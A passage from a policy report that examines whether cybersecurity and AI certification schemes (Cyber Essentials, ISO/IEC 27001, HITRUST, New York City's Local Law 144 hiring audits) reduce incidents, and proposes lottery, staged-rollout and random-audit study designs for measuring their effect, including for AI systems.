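With these numbers, selection alone could not produce a gap of 92 per cent. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the rates would be 1 and 6 per cent, a gap of 83 per cent. But selection and differences in claiming could together produce the larger gap. If certified firms had 60 per cent fewer incidents and claimed only a fifth as often after an incident, they would make 92 per cent fewer claims. These figures are invented, and Such and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that certification prevents some incidents, but the insurance statistic can't show how many.

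Adjusting for company size and industry helps only to the extent that careful firms differ from careless ones in size or industry. Two accountancy firms with 30 staff each can differ greatly in how quickly they install updates. An analyst would need to know how careful each firm was before it joined the scheme, and the government's evaluation didn't record that.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and HITRUST

Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly measured share prices, profits and productivity, and there is little good evidence on whether holders suffer fewer breaches. In DSIT's survey, 42 per cent of the 53 organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, and some of these organisations may have had good substitutes for the missing controls. But the finding is plausible, because a company can run a good management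 system and still decide, on its own assessment of the risk, to leave old software in place.

Differences in reporting would also complicate any comparison of breach rates between certified and uncertified organisations. DSIT cites a British government survey in which organisations that followed at least one security standard were more likely to report an incident than those that followed none.

HITRUST, the owner of the private security catalogue, publishes breach rates for its own clients. By its count, 0.64 per cent of the environments it had certified (the systems and sites covered by a certificate) reported a breach over 2022 and 2023, and 0.59 per cent in 2024. HITRUST also sells the certificates. The earlier figure covers two years, so if HITRUST counted both in the same way, the yearly rate went up.

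The rates are low, but it is hard to know what to compare them with. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 43 per cent of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. That figure is not comparable with HITRUST's 0.59 per cent, because the survey counts attacks as well as breaches and covers whole companies. A fair comparison would need uncertified hospitals and suppliers of similar size, with the same definition of a breach and the same duty to report it. HITRUST's clients are also likely to be careful to begin with, since its assessments are expensive and many of them need to satisfy large hospitals.

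HITRUST collects breach reports every year and publishes the resulting breach rate. If it also published its clients' breach rates from the years before they were certified, outsiders could see whether the rates fell after certification.

### New York City's hiring audits

The closest thing to a real case of AI certification is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

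The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool puts forward 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an audit can reveal a large disparity without the law requiring the employer to act, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

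In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues tested how many employers complied by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them, since it applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A job applicant looking at the website can't tell these cases from a violation, and neither could the researchers. An employer with embarrassing ratios also has a reason to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions. The published audits may therefore come from the fairer tools, which is the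 selection problem again.

The findings date from the law's first year, so compliance might have improved since. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

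The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. One reason was that three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

Local Law 144 has therefore produced few published audits, and nobody has shown that it made hiring fairer. Because the law failed more in its scope and enforcement than in its auditing, a scheme owner can learn very little from it about what a well-run audit would achieve. It does show that a legal duty to be audited can have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them and nobody checks.

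No published study appears to link using the AI RMF, or holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, to fewer AI incidents. This kind of study would be difficult because NIST keeps no register of organisations that follow the framework, and the earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are only now reaching their first renewal. Researchers would also have trouble finding incidents to count, because the United States has no compulsory channel for reporting AI failures.

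### Studies that could measure the effect

A good study needs a comparison group that differs from the certified companies only in not yet being certified. A lottery is the fairest way to get one, and Britain may have an opportunity to hold one. In November 2026 the government announced a £2.4 million fund that gives small and medium-sized firms 75 per cent off a new Cyber Essentials certificate, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). If the discount averaged £300 and the whole fund went on discounts, it would subsidise 8,000 certificates. If 16,000 firms applied, the government could choose the recipients at random and then follow both the firms that got the discount and those that didn't.

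If 5 per cent of the losing firms had a serious incident the next year and the discount cut the rate among the winners to 4 per cent, a study of this size would detect the difference more than eight times in ten. Some winners would never use the discount, but the analyst should still compare all the winners with all the losers, because comparing only the firms that got certified would reintroduce selection bias. If half the winners got certified and none of the losers did, the certificate's effect on the firms that got it would be about twice the difference between the groups.

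Where a lottery is politically awkward, a government can introduce a requirement in stages. If the Department of Defense ever revives outside assessments under CMMC, it could divide contractors into groups by the last digit of their registration number and bring in one group each year. If the incident rate in the first group fell from 5 to 3 per cent in its first year, while the rate in the groups still waiting fell from 5 to 4.5 per cent, half a percentage point of the first group's fall would have happened anyway, and the assessment would account for the other 1.5 points. This would also answer whether self-assessment improves security at all, which the department asked contractors in 2026.

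Under staged rules, companies that know their turn is coming may prepare early. The waiting groups would then improve too, and the study would understate the effect of certification. Contractors could also distort the comparison by moving work to suppliers whose turn is later.

Rule changes sometimes create a staged rollout by accident. According to ITPro, the April 2026 update of Cyber Essentials made multi-factor authentication compulsory on all cloud services that offer it. Since certificates last a year, a firm that renewed just before the change could presumably comply almost a year later than one that renewed just after it. Renewal dates mostly depend on when a firm first applied, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Researchers could use insurers' or police records to compare how often attackers took over each group's cloud accounts during those months. The result would apply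 to only one control, but it would be much better evidence than comparing firms that chose certification with firms that didn't.

Random re-audits would instead test whether certified companies meet the requirements. Each year, the government could pick 300 holders of the basic Cyber Essentials certificate at random and pay an assessor to give them the Plus test at short notice. If a fifth of them failed, the true share among all holders would probably be between about 15 and 25 per cent. This estimate would be much more informative about the scheme than the failure rate of 1.1 per cent.

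Random checks can also reduce harm, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found a similar effect in California, where the workplace safety regulator chose some high-risk workplaces for inspection at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The regulator could impose fines, so a private audit might achieve less. But researchers can measure the effect of inspections when workplaces are chosen at random, as they were here.

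Insurance claims are the cheapest source of data, and insurers could make the Cyber Essentials figure far more informative without a new study. They could publish the number of policies and claims in each group, broken down by company size and industry. They could also compare companies that gave the same answers about their safeguards when they applied for cover, since those answers roughly indicate how careful a company was. Comparing each company's claims before and after certification would help too, although companies often get certified after a bad year, and the next year is usually better whether or not they do.

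#### Applying these designs to AI

Most studies that count incidents by company will be unable to show whether certification reduces harm, because serious AI incidents will be too rare and certified companies too few. If 2 per cent of uncertified companies had a serious incident each year and certification cut that to 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An AI certification scheme may have only a few hundred certified companies in its early years.

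Researchers can collect far more data by counting an AI system's errors than by counting only the harms that result. For software that flags suspected brain bleeds, hospitals could count the bleeds it missed and a radiologist later found. A group of 24 hospitals could agree to adopt a new requirement in random order, three hospitals each quarter for two years, and compare the missed bleeds at hospitals that had adopted it with those at hospitals still waiting.

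The study would have to test a requirement that some hospitals can meet while others do not. If a certificate led the vendor to improve the software, all 24 hospitals would get the better version at once, and the comparison would show no effect. Testing the software on a hospital's own scans before installing it, as in the invented requirement based on MEASURE 2.3, would suit the design. Some hospitals would find that the software worked badly on their scanners and change the settings or refuse to install it, and the study would show how many missed bleeds that prevented.

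A lender's scoring model is harder to study, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and track whether they repay. If applicants from one group repaid more often than their scores predicted, their scores were too low. Lenders would lose some money on the sample, so few would volunteer, and a regulator or a certification scheme might have to require it.

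For chatbots and general assistants, reviewers would have to read sample conversations and judge which answers were harmful. They should define harm in writing before the study starts and judge the answers without knowing which companies are certified. Otherwise a certified company that records its failures carefully will again look worse than a competitor that keeps no records.
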